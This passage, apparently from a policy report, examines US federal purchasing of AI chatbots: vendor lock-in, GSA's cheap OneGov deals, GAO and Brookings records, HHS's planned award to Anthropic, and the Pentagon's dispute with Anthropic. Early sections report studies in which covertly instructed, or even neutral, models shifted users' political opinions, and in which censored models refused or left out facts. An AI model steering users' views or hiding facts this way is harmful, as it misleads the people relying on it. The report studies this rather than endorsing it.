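All of these changes except the last are statistically significant. The Democrats moved about eight dollars in every hundred from education and welfare to the other two services, which is a large effect for a short chat averaging five messages.

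In the other task, people gave opinions on obscure subjects, such as a 1900 law on wildlife trade. Slanted models again shifted people's opinions, though not in every case. On subjects that liberals tend to support, the neutral model also shifted the opinions of people in both parties in the liberal direction, so a model can influence people without being instructed to.

About 54% of the people who used a biased model noticed the bias, but noticing it did not measurably reduce its effect on them. People who said they knew more about AI than average seemed somewhat less affected. The experiment was too small to settle either point, and Fisher and colleagues did not assign awareness or knowledge at random.

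Writing assistants may influence people less visibly, because users are thinking about their text rather than asking for advice. *Reactive Writers* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which an opinionated assistant changed both what people wrote and what they believed afterwards, often without their noticing. Fisher and colleagues call the evidence on automatic text suggestions mixed. Even if a writer's views do not change, readers may get the wrong impression of them. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) reports large studies of how AI help alters the way people perceive writers and their views. A minister who reads briefings drafted with a single default model could misjudge what the officials who wrote them think.

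Fisher and colleagues measured opinions immediately after the conversation, so their result does not show whether the effect lasts. Their participants were members of the public and the budget was imaginary. An official preparing a real budget has legal duties and can consult colleagues and earlier budgets, all of which should reduce a model's influence. But the official may also consult the same model every day for years.

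### Who can change a model's political answers

Fisher and colleagues made GPT-3.5 partisan without retraining it, by adding a few lines of instructions that users could not see. On a standard political questionnaire, the neutral version declined to take a position on 76% of the questions, the conservative version on 6%, and the liberal version on none. A vendor can do the same to a model it hosts, and so can an agency that writes the instructions for its own chatbot.

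Audits of models as released also find political patterns. *IssueBench* (2025) used about 2.5 million realistic writing requests on 212 political issues and found that models from different developers lean in similar directions. On a subset of 20 issues, all the models were closer to Democratic than to Republican voters. An agency that switched vendors to avoid this lean might find it in the new model as well.

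State censorship produces bigger differences between models. Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025), in *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, asked 14 Western, Chinese and Russian models about political figures in six languages. They counted both outright refusals and answers that left out or played down important facts. They found some censorship everywhere, mostly tailored to the developer's domestic audience.

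*Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), which tests models on Taiwan's status, traces China's restrictions to a 2017 cybersecurity law and 2020 rules on online content. These require companies to filter what they publish and penalise those that do not. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) cites a study by Pan and Xu in which Chinese models refused sensitive political questions more often than other models, gave shorter answers and made more errors.

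Downloading a model's weights does not necessarily remove its censorship. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* reports that earlier tests found DeepSeek's R1 avoided politically sensitive questions in several languages, and that models trained on its answers did the same. This suggests that the restrictions come partly from training, not just from a filter on the company's servers. A government that runs an open-weight model on its own machines therefore still has to test for restrictions the developer built in. Repeating these tests after each update could also help check whether vendors comply with US rules on "unbiased" AI.

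### From test questions to government offices

Most of the switching experiments used programming or puzzles, where a computer can check the answer. The automatic methods for adapting prompts and agents depend on such checks. A computer can't check a letter refusing a permit in the same way, so people have to read the new model's work. As an invented example, suppose an agency has 20 important prompts, wants to review 200 answers for each, and allows five minutes per answer. It needs about 333 hours of staff time before it can switch safely, even if software rewrites the prompts automatically. The experiments also leave out retraining staff and obtaining a new security approval.

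The hiring simulations probably exaggerate in the other direction, because the employers in them always follow the model's ranking. In practice, a caseworker can overrule a model and an applicant can appeal. How much this protects applicants depends on how often overworked staff disagree with the software, which a multiple-choice test cannot measure.

An agency could learn more the next time it changes models. If it introduced the new model to some offices before others, in random order, it could compare the two groups on the time staff spent, the errors reviewers found and the decisions overturned on appeal. It could also give officials in both groups the same practice budget after a week and again after six months, to see whether any difference in their choices grew or faded.

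## Audits and contract records on agencies' dependence on vendors

Audits, contract databases and renewals can help show whether agencies are already stuck with a vendor. Experiments cannot show this, though they can estimate what it would cost an agency to change models. The records need careful reading, because an agency that renews a contract for its low price looks much the same in them as one that renews because it cannot afford to leave.

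### Thirteen purchases under audit

GAO based its April 2026 audit of AI purchasing on interviews with officials and on 44 contracts and agreements that agencies awarded between September 2018 and February 2025. These awards covered 13 systems, which GAO chose for variety from public inventories, news reports and a classified list of more than 200 military AI activities. The audit can therefore show that a problem exists, but not how common it is. GAO did not measure switching costs, though several of its findings concern conditions in which the theory predicts lock-in.

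Vendors prompted some of the purchases. Besides the unrequested chatbot in GSA's maintenance software, the Department of Veterans Affairs ordered medical software that included AI features, though it had no specific requirement for AI. According to GAO, agencies get new features sooner this way, but their contracts may contain no terms on AI, which exposes them to unexpected costs and to models that become less reliable over time. An existing supplier can also become an agency's AI supplier without anyone comparing its model with competing ones.

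Agencies are short of people who could make that comparison. GAO interviewed officials at five agencies, and all five had trouble getting access to experts such as data scientists and software engineers. The shortage delayed purchasing work at the federal cybersecurity agency. FEMA, the disaster agency, needed a planning tool quickly and got it through an existing contract. That contract did not let FEMA require the vendor to keep testing the tool, and an agency that cannot test its current model will struggle to test a replacement.

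Officials at all five agencies also found it hard to work out what AI would cost. The Army received a proposal to license targeting software for a new combat vehicle at about $300,000 per vehicle per year, or more than $500 million a year in total. It refused and is looking for cheaper terms. It could refuse relatively easily because it had not yet built its fleet around the software. Officials on another Army project told GAO that buyers often budget for training a model but overlook the infrastructure the model will need for years afterwards.

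The Defense Department first funded Maven, a military programme that uses AI to pick out possible targets in images, without well-defined requirements because it wanted new capabilities as fast as possible. Officials then found that they could not hold vendors to weekly deliverables, so they wrote more specific requirements and data rights into later contracts. They also held a two-day meeting on data rights, partly to work out which ones would keep future contracts competitive, and still wanted more training afterwards. Officials reported giving small contracts to several vendors and testing their products before making larger commitments, which helps to keep alternative vendors available.

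Agencies have retired three of the 13 systems, so leaving an AI vendor is possible. Veterans Affairs dropped software that searched survey responses for signs of suicide risk, because it added too little to existing tools to justify the cost. FEMA had retired both its planning tool and its damage-assessment model by February 2026. FEMA had earlier kept the damage-assessment vendor for another 12 months, although its officials knew the model struggled to distinguish types of dwelling. But these were specialised tools, and the one for veterans never went into full use. Replacing a chatbot that a whole department uses every day would probably be much harder.

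None of the four agencies that bought the 13 systems required officials to record what they had learned from buying or dropping AI. All four accepted GAO's recommendation to start requiring this. Until they do, an agency that wants to change vendors will have little information to draw on besides its own experience.

### Many contracts, few model names

In *Federal AI Spending in 2026*, Dawson, Denford and Desouza summarise their Brookings analysis, which covers many more purchases in much less detail. It uses contract data from Leadership Connect, a commercial provider of information about government. The analysis counts 472 federal AI contracts in 2022, 961 in 2024 and 1,743 in 2026. The number of agencies with at least one contract rose from 17 to 28, out of 441. The money agencies had committed rose from $675 million in 2024 to $7.2 billion in 2026.

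These totals depend heavily on what counts as AI. GovWin IQ's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Spending Trends, FY 2022-2024* (2025), a market analysis for contractors, found $5.6 billion in federal AI contract spending over those three years and growth of only 6%. Some of the later surge that Brookings found may come from agencies and contractors labelling more of their work "AI".

Contract value is concentrated in one department and a few firms. The Defense Department holds 1,319 of the 1,743 contracts, with an average potential value of about $69 million, compared with about $2.6 million for the other 424. Dawson and his co-authors say that Palantir, MITRE, ECS Federal, Booz Allen Hamilton and SAIC, all established contractors, dominate total contract value. Most vendors (87%) have only one or two contracts.

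Brookings' first analysis, *Understanding artificial intelligence spending by the U.S. federal government*, described a fragmented market in which small vendors generally had a single contract each. Large firms now dominate the market, though many small ones remain. Dawson and colleagues consider this mix healthy, because small firms keep experimenting while large ones build systems for whole agencies. They are less happy that only 12 contracts were reserved for small businesses owned by disabled veterans and that one went to a small business owned by a woman.

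This concentration is weak evidence of lock-in. Agencies have committed only about 8% of the $91.8 billion that the contracts could be worth, and they can decline to buy the rest. A large contract makes it easier for an agency to give the same firm more work, but the firm may have won that contract in a fair competition. Showing lock-in would require data on what happened when agencies had a chance to leave a vendor.

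The totals are also a poor guide to which models officials use. They list the contractor but not the models in its product. The most widely available models barely appear in the totals, because agencies bought them for a dollar or less. Brookings counts $138 million in AI contracts at the health department, and a one-dollar contract covering the entire workforce would not visibly change that figure.

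### Microsoft's free security upgrade

Cheap offers to the US government have a recent precedent. *The Federal Government Is Rushing Toward AI* (Dudley, 2026) draws on two years of reporting for ProPublica, a nonprofit newsroom, about how agencies adopted cloud computing. In the early 2020s, after a series of cyberattacks linked to Russia, China and Iran, the Biden administration asked technology companies for help. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, pledged $150 million in technical services to help agencies improve their security. The company also offered government customers a "free" security upgrade.

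Agencies came to depend on the upgraded products and then had to pay for them, a sequence that resembles bargain-then-ripoff pricing. Dudley presents the episode as a warning about the AI deals of 2025.

The sequence alone does not prove lock-in, since an agency pleased with the upgrade would also have kept paying. The Agriculture Department's decision to pay extra for Microsoft Office is clearer evidence, because the department wanted to avoid the expense of switching. Agencies also got real help from Microsoft while they were under attack.

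Security software is harder to replace than a chatbot, because an agency that removes it is exposed to attack until the replacement works. Staff can keep using an old chatbot alongside a new one for months. The precedent is therefore more relevant to AI that agencies build into their case files and networks than to chatbots.

### Four models for a dollar or less

In August 2025, GSA's OneGov programme began offering leading AI models to the whole government for almost nothing.

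| Model | First offer | What came next |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | $1 per agency for a year | Tokens at half price from October 2026 to December 2028 |
| Claude | $1 for a year | Extended to 31 October 2026, then tokens at 40% off |
| Gemini | $0.47 per agency for a year | Open to new orders until 15 November 2026, with no successor announced by late October |
| Grok | $0.42 per agency for 18 months | The original term runs into 2027 |

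The offers were for full commercial products. GSA (2025) announced the first, for ChatGPT Enterprise, on 6 August. Six days later, it added Anthropic's Claude for Enterprise and Claude for Government, in an offer open to Congress and the courts as well as federal agencies. On 21 August, GSA announced a deal with Google that combined Gemini models with cloud services and tools for building agents, and built on an earlier 71% discount on Google's office software. The offer for Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, followed in September.

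GSA announced the Claude price as $1, but *Anthropic extends its GSA OneGov deal for Claude by one month* (Will, 2026) gives it as $1 per user. The difference hardly matters for lock-in, because either price is far below the $15 per user per month that OpenAI later said it was waiving for government customers.

The deals did not set a price for the second year. When Google's offer began, nobody outside the company knew what Gemini would cost later, according to FedScoop, a news site that covers federal technology. OpenAI said that after a year agencies would have to sign a paid agreement or give up access. Carahsoft, the only reseller of the $1 Claude offer, originally told buyers that both the offer and their access would end on 10 August 2026. Under such terms, a vendor can later raise its price by as much as it would cost the agency to leave.

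The Gemini offer gave agencies more help getting started. The 47-cent price applied to the first 12 months after purchase and came with training and free help setting up secure parts of Google's cloud, according to *Transforming Federal AI Adoption*, a post for Carahsoft (Khalsa, 2026). This help was useful, but work that agencies do inside one company's cloud can make it harder for them to move to another provider.

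It also means that agencies could keep the price after the offer ended. If Google kept the same terms when it extended the deadline, an agency that ordered in the last week would pay 47 cents until November 2027. Some agencies may therefore start paying Gemini's post-offer price a full year after ChatGPT's. By late October 2026, neither GSA nor Google had given details of what would replace the offer.

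Agencies responded quickly, placing more than 120 orders by May 2026, which made the tools available to about 3.4 million people across the government, according to FedScoop's *GSA official on OneGov AI deals* (2026). The number of people with access is a poor guide to how many use the tools. OpenAI reported over a million users across federal, state and local governments, but that figure does not measure how many relied on ChatGPT for their work.

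### From a flat fee to a meter

OpenAI was the first to change how it charged. Will (2026), in *OpenAI, GSA strike OneGov deal for ChatGPT through 2028*, reports that agencies now pay for the tokens they use, at half price, and can buy directly, from resellers or through cloud marketplaces. OpenAI is waiving its monthly licence fee, and the deal also covers state, local and tribal governments, making about 23 million people eligible in total. GSA describes the terms as 27 months of "stable, discounted pricing", with no minimum order.

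Anthropic followed on 27 October, offering a 40% discount on tokens with no minimum purchase. *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* (Wilkinson, 2026) describes agencies as contending with their dependence on promotional prices. Birgit Smeltzer, who directs GSA's office for information technology products, had already said in August that prices would "eventually increase".

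The terms of the new OneGov deals do not fit very well with the theory that a vendor attracts customers with a low price and then overcharges them once they cannot leave, although the increase looks like an example of it. A vendor exploiting customers who cannot leave would charge them more than new ones. Under these deals, an agency that has used ChatGPT for a year gets the same 50% discount as one that has never tried it, and both pay less than the commercial price. If the theory is right, OpenAI will have more room to raise prices when the deal ends in 2028, because agencies may have built much more around the product by then.

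Agencies could face higher costs before then, because a percentage discount does not cap the price. Suppose a vendor charges $10 per million tokens for its current model and $25 for the next one. An agency with a 50% discount would pay $5 for the first and $12.50 for the second. GSA officials told GAO that new model versions often cost much more, and that they test the models repeatedly to see whether the improvements justify the price.

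Billing by the token also makes budgets less predictable. Wilkinson cites the analyst firm Gartner, which says that vendors are not open enough about how they count and charge for tokens. Tracy Woo of Forrester, another analyst firm, warns that a few heavy users can account for much of the cost. In a hypothetical office, 900 staff each use $3 of tokens a month and 100 each use $60, perhaps because they run agents, so the monthly bill is $8,700. If the heavy users triple their use, the bill rises to $20,700, even though the other 90% of staff use no more than before.

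The new pricing makes it easier for agencies to avoid lock-in. An agency that pays for every seat has to buy a second set of licences to keep a rival available, and may decide it cannot justify the expense. Under the new pricing, which has no minimum order or platform fee, the agency pays a second vendor nothing until somebody uses its model. It can send the rival a small share of its work to test the model and keep staff familiar with it. It would still have to pay to build and maintain any software connections the second model needs.

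### The health department's planned award to Anthropic

Alder reports in *HHS rolls out Claude departmentwide* that the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) gave all its workers ChatGPT in the autumn of 2025 and Claude in December. Jim O'Neill, the deputy secretary, told staff they could use either one or "ask both and compare the responses". Offering two vendors' products was a sensible start, because staff who know both can more easily stop using either one.

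In early March 2026, HHS turned Claude off after President Trump ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. An employee of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which is part of HHS, said the decision would "basically wipe out 18 months of efforts", according to NOTUS's *HHS Tells Employees to Stop Using Anthropic’s Claude*. Claude had been available across the department for only about three months, so the employee probably meant earlier work at the FDA. A court suspended the order later in March, and GSA restored Anthropic's products on 3 April, according to the law-firm post *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*.

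HHS had not chosen to leave, so the interruption gives some unusual evidence about switching costs. The FDA began moving Elsa, its staff chatbot, from Claude to Google's Gemini, so changing models was at least feasible. The employee's comment suggests that switching was also expensive for some teams, but one person's estimate cannot show the cost to the whole department.

On 19 October, HHS announced that it intended to give Anthropic a sole-source award to keep Claude running. In the official notice, quoted in *HHS to make sole-source award to Anthropic ahead of broader AI competition* (Alder, 2026), the department calls this a "limited continuity of services award". The $1 offer was due to end on 31 October, and *HHS plans no-bid enterprise AI deal with Anthropic* (Bruce, 2026) also links the plan to that date.

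The department argued that only Claude could meet its needs, which it listed as chat, drafting, summarising, data analysis, access to applications and administrative controls. It wrote that "the capability is specific to one provider" because Claude belongs to Anthropic and the requirement was to continue the existing Claude service.

This reasoning is circular. Any customer could rule out every other supplier by defining its need as more of what it already has. HHS had been offering its staff ChatGPT for a year, and ChatGPT can also chat, draft and summarise. If HHS really could not replace Claude, the reason was probably what it had built around the model. Alder points out that the notice does not make clear which existing agreements the award would continue.

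Jessica Tillipman, who specialises in government procurement law at George Washington University, told Alder that the notice looked like an admission of dependence. She described HHS's attitude as "this is going to be a pain, so let's just keep it going". If the department found changing vendors too difficult or expensive, she said, it had negotiated badly despite many warnings about lock-in. She also doubted that such general chatbot services justified avoiding a competition.

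A more sympathetic explanation is that, without some arrangement, HHS risked cutting off a service its staff used every day. The notice appeared 12 days before the $1 offer ended, and GSA had not yet announced new terms for Claude. The order to stop using Anthropic's products had also disrupted any planning for the renewal. HHS said it would later hold a competition and sign agreements with several vendors, from which its offices could order AI services. If that competition is held soon and is open to everyone, the award will have been a temporary measure.

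However, HHS knew when it introduced Claude that the $1 price was temporary. It could have started the competition in the spring or summer. When HHS published the notice, it was unclear whether the competition had begun. HHS and Anthropic did not answer Alder's questions.

Officials also have a reason to overstate how much they need a particular supplier, because under the rules they must explain why no other will do. The notice may therefore describe real dependence, or it may be a poor excuse for avoiding the work of a competition. Either would help Anthropic. If the notice is an excuse, HHS could hold the competition, but it could reduce real dependence only by making its systems easier to move.

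From 27 October, the new OneGov deal gave agencies access to Claude at a 40% discount without requiring them to commit to any amount, which should have made a separate award less necessary. GAO notes that orders from GSA's catalogues legally count as full and open competition if officials follow the ordering procedures. Such an order could leave HHS just as dependent on Claude without producing a sole-source notice. A count of sole-source awards would therefore miss some of the dependence that concerns Tillipman.

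### GSA's case for the deals

GSA presents the cheap offers as trials. Laura Stanton, the acting head of its purchasing service, said agencies wanted to try new technologies "before committing to a lengthy acquisition". She described paying by use as the next step for agencies that now rely on AI in their regular work, and invited more companies to join.

Officials who have used a product for a year can judge it better than those who have only read a bid. Offering several models at once also makes GSA less likely to choose a single winner, provided agencies try more than one. Smeltzer said some agencies had used the OneGov offers to negotiate their own contracts outside GSA, which suggests that they still had some bargaining power.

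Geoffrey Sage, a division director in NASA's procurement office, said at the same August event that OneGov had been "tremendous in order to really prove value" and had helped the agency balance speed and cost. Agencies that are this satisfied may renew without being locked in. But they can still become dependent on a vendor, and may not notice until the price rises or a better product appears.

GSA also points to the money saved, which it put at about $1.68 billion in September. *OneGov savings balloon to over $1.6B as agencies weigh future of AI* (Robles, 2026) reports the total in August. Around $1.4 billion of the September figure came from AI agreements, so more than four-fifths of the savings depended largely on temporary offers.

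The $1.4 billion is about $400 for each of the 3.5 million employees who gained access. The true saving depends on what agencies would have bought otherwise. They saved the whole amount if they would have paid full price for every employee. If they would have bought licences for only one employee in ten, they saved about $140 million, and the other employees gained a service that their agencies would not have bought at full price. The smaller figure may be more accurate, since $1.4 billion is twice what Brookings found the whole government had committed to AI contracts in 2024.

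Even a smaller saving would be worthwhile, though GSA reports the saving while the agencies pay the later price. GSA's account would be fairer if it also published what the same agencies pay for the same models the following year.

### Telling lock-in from low prices

The HHS notice is the strongest sign of lock-in to a language model in these records, but it is a single case. Most of the other records fit less worrying explanations equally well.

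| Record | Most likely reading | What would be stronger evidence of lock-in |
|---|---|---|
| GAO's 13 systems | Conditions that can lead to lock-in, along with some successful exits | An agency that wanted a rival's system but could not afford to move |
| Brookings' contract data | Concentration among contractors, mostly in defence | Contractors keeping work after rivals made better offers |
| Microsoft's free upgrade | Probable lock-in, but to security software | Agencies paying more than a suitable rival charged |
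| The first OneGov offers | Low prices | Renewals at prices above what new customers pay |
| NASA's praise | A satisfied user | Staff preferring a rival in blind tests while the agency stayed |
| The HHS notice | Probable dependence, though HHS had reason to overstate it | The promised competition never taking place, or requirements that only Claude could meet |

Some of this evidence should be easier to collect when agencies pay by the token, because their bills show how much work goes to each vendor and therefore which model has become an agency's default.

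The deals also ended on different dates, which created a natural experiment. In October 2026, agencies on the new terms paid for every ChatGPT token, while Claude was still available for $1 and Gemini for 47 cents. An agency with more than one of them could save money by steering its staff away from ChatGPT for the month. If agencies tried this and ChatGPT's share of requests fell sharply, switching must have been fairly easy. If its share barely changed, staff either depended on ChatGPT or preferred it, and blind tests could help show which. A month is short, and many employees may not have known about the price change, so the clearest results would come from agencies that told their staff.

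## Case reports of politics deciding which model the state buys

In most of the contract records, price and habit explain why an agency kept its vendor, but in a few cases politicians seem to have decided which model the government could use. Some suggest that officials used contracts to control or punish a supplier. Others suggest, on thinner evidence, that a supplier gained from its access to politicians. The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic is by far the best documented case, because a lawsuit forced the government to produce its internal records.

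### How the Pentagon and Anthropic fell out

American intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the military always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack without a person making the decision. The Pentagon still gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California finds in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) that the Pentagon identified no supply-chain risk from the company before 2 March 2026.

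The Pentagon and Anthropic began negotiating a wider deployment in autumn 2025. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons. On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" wording into every Pentagon AI contract.

Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but gave it until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he said, he would either declare it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act, an emergency law, to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February.

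On social media the next afternoon, before the deadline, President Trump called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company" and ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology immediately, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Pentagon. About an hour later, Hegseth wrote that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. On 3 March he formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier from sensitive systems. A memorandum of 5 March gave military offices 180 days to remove the company's products.

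### What each side wanted

The Pentagon mainly argues that officials who answer to voters should decide how to fight, within the law, and that suppliers should not add their own limits. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, said Anthropic had proposed that the military call the company in real time to request exceptions. He also said one of its executives had questioned the use of Claude in an operation. He feared that the company might disable the model or change its behaviour during a war. The government later stopped relying on the claim that Anthropic could access a model already in use, and argued instead that the company could secretly build its moral views into the next version. The America First Policy Institute filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the D.C. Circuit. It argues that a company may refuse military work, but should not become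 embedded in military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations".

Anthropic mainly argues that Claude is not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that existing law does not anticipate what AI can do with information about ordinary Americans. The model might also collect more about them than its user intended. The company accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions, and told officials it did not object to the operation that Michael mentioned. Its limits were only contractual. Anthropic could not see what the military asked Claude, or alter or shut down a model after delivery. The Pentagon and its contractors also tested each new version before use. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the military move to another supplier. In court, the company's lawyer argued that a government that distrusts a model can simply decline to buy it, according to Axios' *Government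 doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). The government's lawyer replied that the Pentagon had chosen the stronger measure because it had to act quickly.

### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth relied on two laws, which the law firm Mayer Brown (2026) describes. Challenges under the newer law must go straight to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, so Anthropic filed two lawsuits on 9 March. The courts reached opposite results.

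| | California district court, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the designation | A defence purchasing law, first enacted in the 2011 defence authorisation act | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Risk that the law describes | An adversary sabotaging or subverting a system | Someone sabotaging a system or "otherwise" manipulating it |
| Does the supplier have to mean harm? | Yes | No |
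| Why officials acted | Mainly Anthropic's public criticism | Anthropic's refusal of the contract terms |
| Result | Designation struck down and the wider bans blocked | Exclusion upheld by two votes to one |

In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. She also read the older law as aimed at covert sabotage, not open disagreement over a contract. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, one whose inner workings people cannot fully inspect. Its only remaining reason for singling out Anthropic was that officials did not trust the company, and their memorandum attributed that distrust largely to what Anthropic had told the press.

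Lin also found serious faults in how the Pentagon made the decision. Michael wrote his four-page risk memorandum one business day after Hegseth publicly ordered the designation. The Pentagon's rules require the under secretary for intelligence to assess the risk, but Michael assessed it himself while negotiating with the company. The law requires the secretary to consider less drastic measures, and Lin found no sign in the record that anyone had.

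Her ruling does not make the Pentagon buy Claude. It can choose another vendor or end its contracts with Anthropic by ordinary lawful means.

In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that the 2018 law covers a supplier whose restrictions could interfere with a system, even if the supplier has no hostile motive. The majority took "manipulate" to mean simply arranging, operating or controlling something with skill, according to *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) by CCIA, a trade association that supported Anthropic in the case. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority worried about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail.

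Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, reading the 2018 law as a defence against people who deliberately subvert systems by deception. She warned that, on the majority's reading, a contractor becomes a risk as soon as it is willing and able to enforce a restriction that the Pentagon finds unreasonable. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, similarly objects that the majority relied on a dictionary even though Congress had explained which threats it had in mind.

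The difference between the laws explains much of the disagreement. A court could reasonably hold that Anthropic's restrictions might "manipulate" a system without holding that Anthropic is an "adversary". The D.C. Circuit also deferred more to the Pentagon on national security. In April it had refused to suspend the designation while the case continued. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* quotes the court weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judges managing military purchases during a war.

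The wording of the laws cannot explain why the courts disagreed about motive, because Anthropic made a retaliation claim in both cases based on the same dispute. According to the headline of Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), the D.C. Circuit's answer was that officials reacted to the refusal of contract terms and not to speech. The refusal and the speech are hard to separate, because Amodei refused the terms in a public statement that criticised them.

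Both rulings can be in force at once. The Pentagon can keep Claude out of its supply chain, while civilian agencies can use it and defence contractors can do unrelated business with Anthropic. But after the September ruling, lawyers quoted in Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors* suggested that contractors consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely.

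On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and that he skipped the notice Congress required. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

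### A general rule or a punishment

Officials who demand the same term from every bidder are not singling anyone out. Hegseth's January instruction covered all of the Pentagon's AI contracts, and he issued it seven weeks before the break with Anthropic. If the Pentagon had done no more than stop buying Claude after Anthropic refused the term, the case would look like an ordinary failed negotiation, even if the term was unwise.

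The other measures went much further, and neither would have made a military system safer. The president's order applied to agencies that have no part in warfare, such as the housing finance regulator and the office that manages federal personnel. Hegseth never withdrew his instruction that contractors stop doing any business with Anthropic, although the government admitted in court that no law allowed him to impose such a ban.

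Officials also behaved as if they did not fear sabotage. Three days before the ban, Hegseth had threatened to compel Anthropic to supply the military, which makes little sense if he thought its product dangerous. On 4 March, the day after the designation and two days after calling the company an unacceptable threat, Michael emailed Amodei about their draft contract, "I think we are very close here."

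The government's best reply is that it would have judged the risk the same way if Anthropic had refused without speaking publicly. It also argued that officials would be unlikely to keep negotiating if the company's speech had angered them. Lin thought the negotiations instead showed that officials were willing to make a quiet deal after publicly punishing the company.

On this evidence, political punishment is the most convincing explanation for the civilian ban and the ban on contractors' outside business. The D.C. Circuit's ruling does little to weaken that conclusion, because it concerns whether the Pentagon could exclude Claude from its own supply chain. That exclusion has a plausible innocent explanation, since a military can sensibly prefer a supplier without special conditions, even if its officials also wanted to make an example of the company.

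The dispute may influence other vendors even if Anthropic wins. Anthropic estimated that the full measures would cut its defence-related revenue by 50% to 100% and its total 2026 revenue by billions of dollars. More than a hundred business customers contacted it with concerns. A vendor deciding whether to restrict how the government uses its model will now consider the risk of such losses. Trade associations told the court their members feared similar treatment, and 38 people who work in AI said the measures would discourage open debate about the technology's risks.

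### What the removal showed about dependence

Agencies found it easy to turn Claude off. GSA suspended it on the government's shared AI platform the day the order was issued, the personnel office blocked access immediately, and the Treasury removed it within a week. These cases show that agencies could keep operating after losing a chatbot overnight, but not that staff worked equally well without it.

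Claude was harder to remove where people had built it into other work. The health department told staff to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives", which suggests that nobody had a complete list. It later sought to keep Claude without competitive bidding. The agency responsible for nuclear weapons told its teams to pause work that used Anthropic's models. Trade associations described terminated contracts, disrupted workflows and companies that had to re-engineer what they sold to the government. Some companies did not know what to do about products that already contained work done with Claude.

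The military needed the most time to replace Claude. News reports in early 2026 described it as the only leading model running on the Pentagon's classified networks. Hegseth required Anthropic to keep supplying it for up to six months, even while calling the company a danger to national security. The long transition probably reflects some dependence, but a careful organisation would also want an orderly handover from a supplier it could replace. The best evidence of dependence would be a list of the systems that took longest to switch and what they lost in the process.

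Anthropic's newest model also drew agencies back. In April the company announced Mythos and offered it to selected users for defensive cybersecurity. Lin's order cites news reports that the National Security Agency and NASA soon began deploying it, and that the White House budget office was preparing rules for other agencies to use it. NASA had cut off at least some access to Anthropic's services only weeks before. An injunction had already suspended the president's order when the deployments began, so agencies were free to return. They seem to have wanted this particular model, rather than being unable to stop using an old one.

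Several of Anthropic's rivals gained. OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break. According to press reports, xAI had accepted the "all lawful use" terms for classified work earlier that week. One of Anthropic's business partners moved a contract with the Food and Drug Administration to a competing model, and the agency began moving its own chatbot to Google's Gemini. These gains do not show that the rivals asked for the ban. Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting Anthropic.

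Lock-in did not protect Anthropic from the order, though it may give vendors some protection. The president could announce the ban in one post, and agencies and contractors had to deal with the consequences.

### How Grok entered federal purchasing

Critics suspect that xAI, the company that owns Grok, benefited from political connections. Its founder, Elon Musk, spent more than $250 million supporting Trump's 2024 campaign, then led the government's cost-cutting team, known as DOGE, until May 2025. Press reports that month said DOGE staff were using Grok to analyse government data and had encouraged officials at the Department of Homeland Security to use it without the department's approval. The department denied that DOGE had pushed employees towards any product.

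xAI was among the four companies that the Pentagon brought in through its July 2025 agreements. Only days earlier, Grok had posted praise of Hitler on Musk's social network, X. A former Pentagon AI specialist told NBC News that nobody there had been discussing xAI when he left in March. The Pentagon said that several leading models had produced questionable output, and that it would manage the risks during its trials. Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote to Hegseth in September to ask how he had chosen xAI and whether Musk had gained an unfair advantage from his access to government information.

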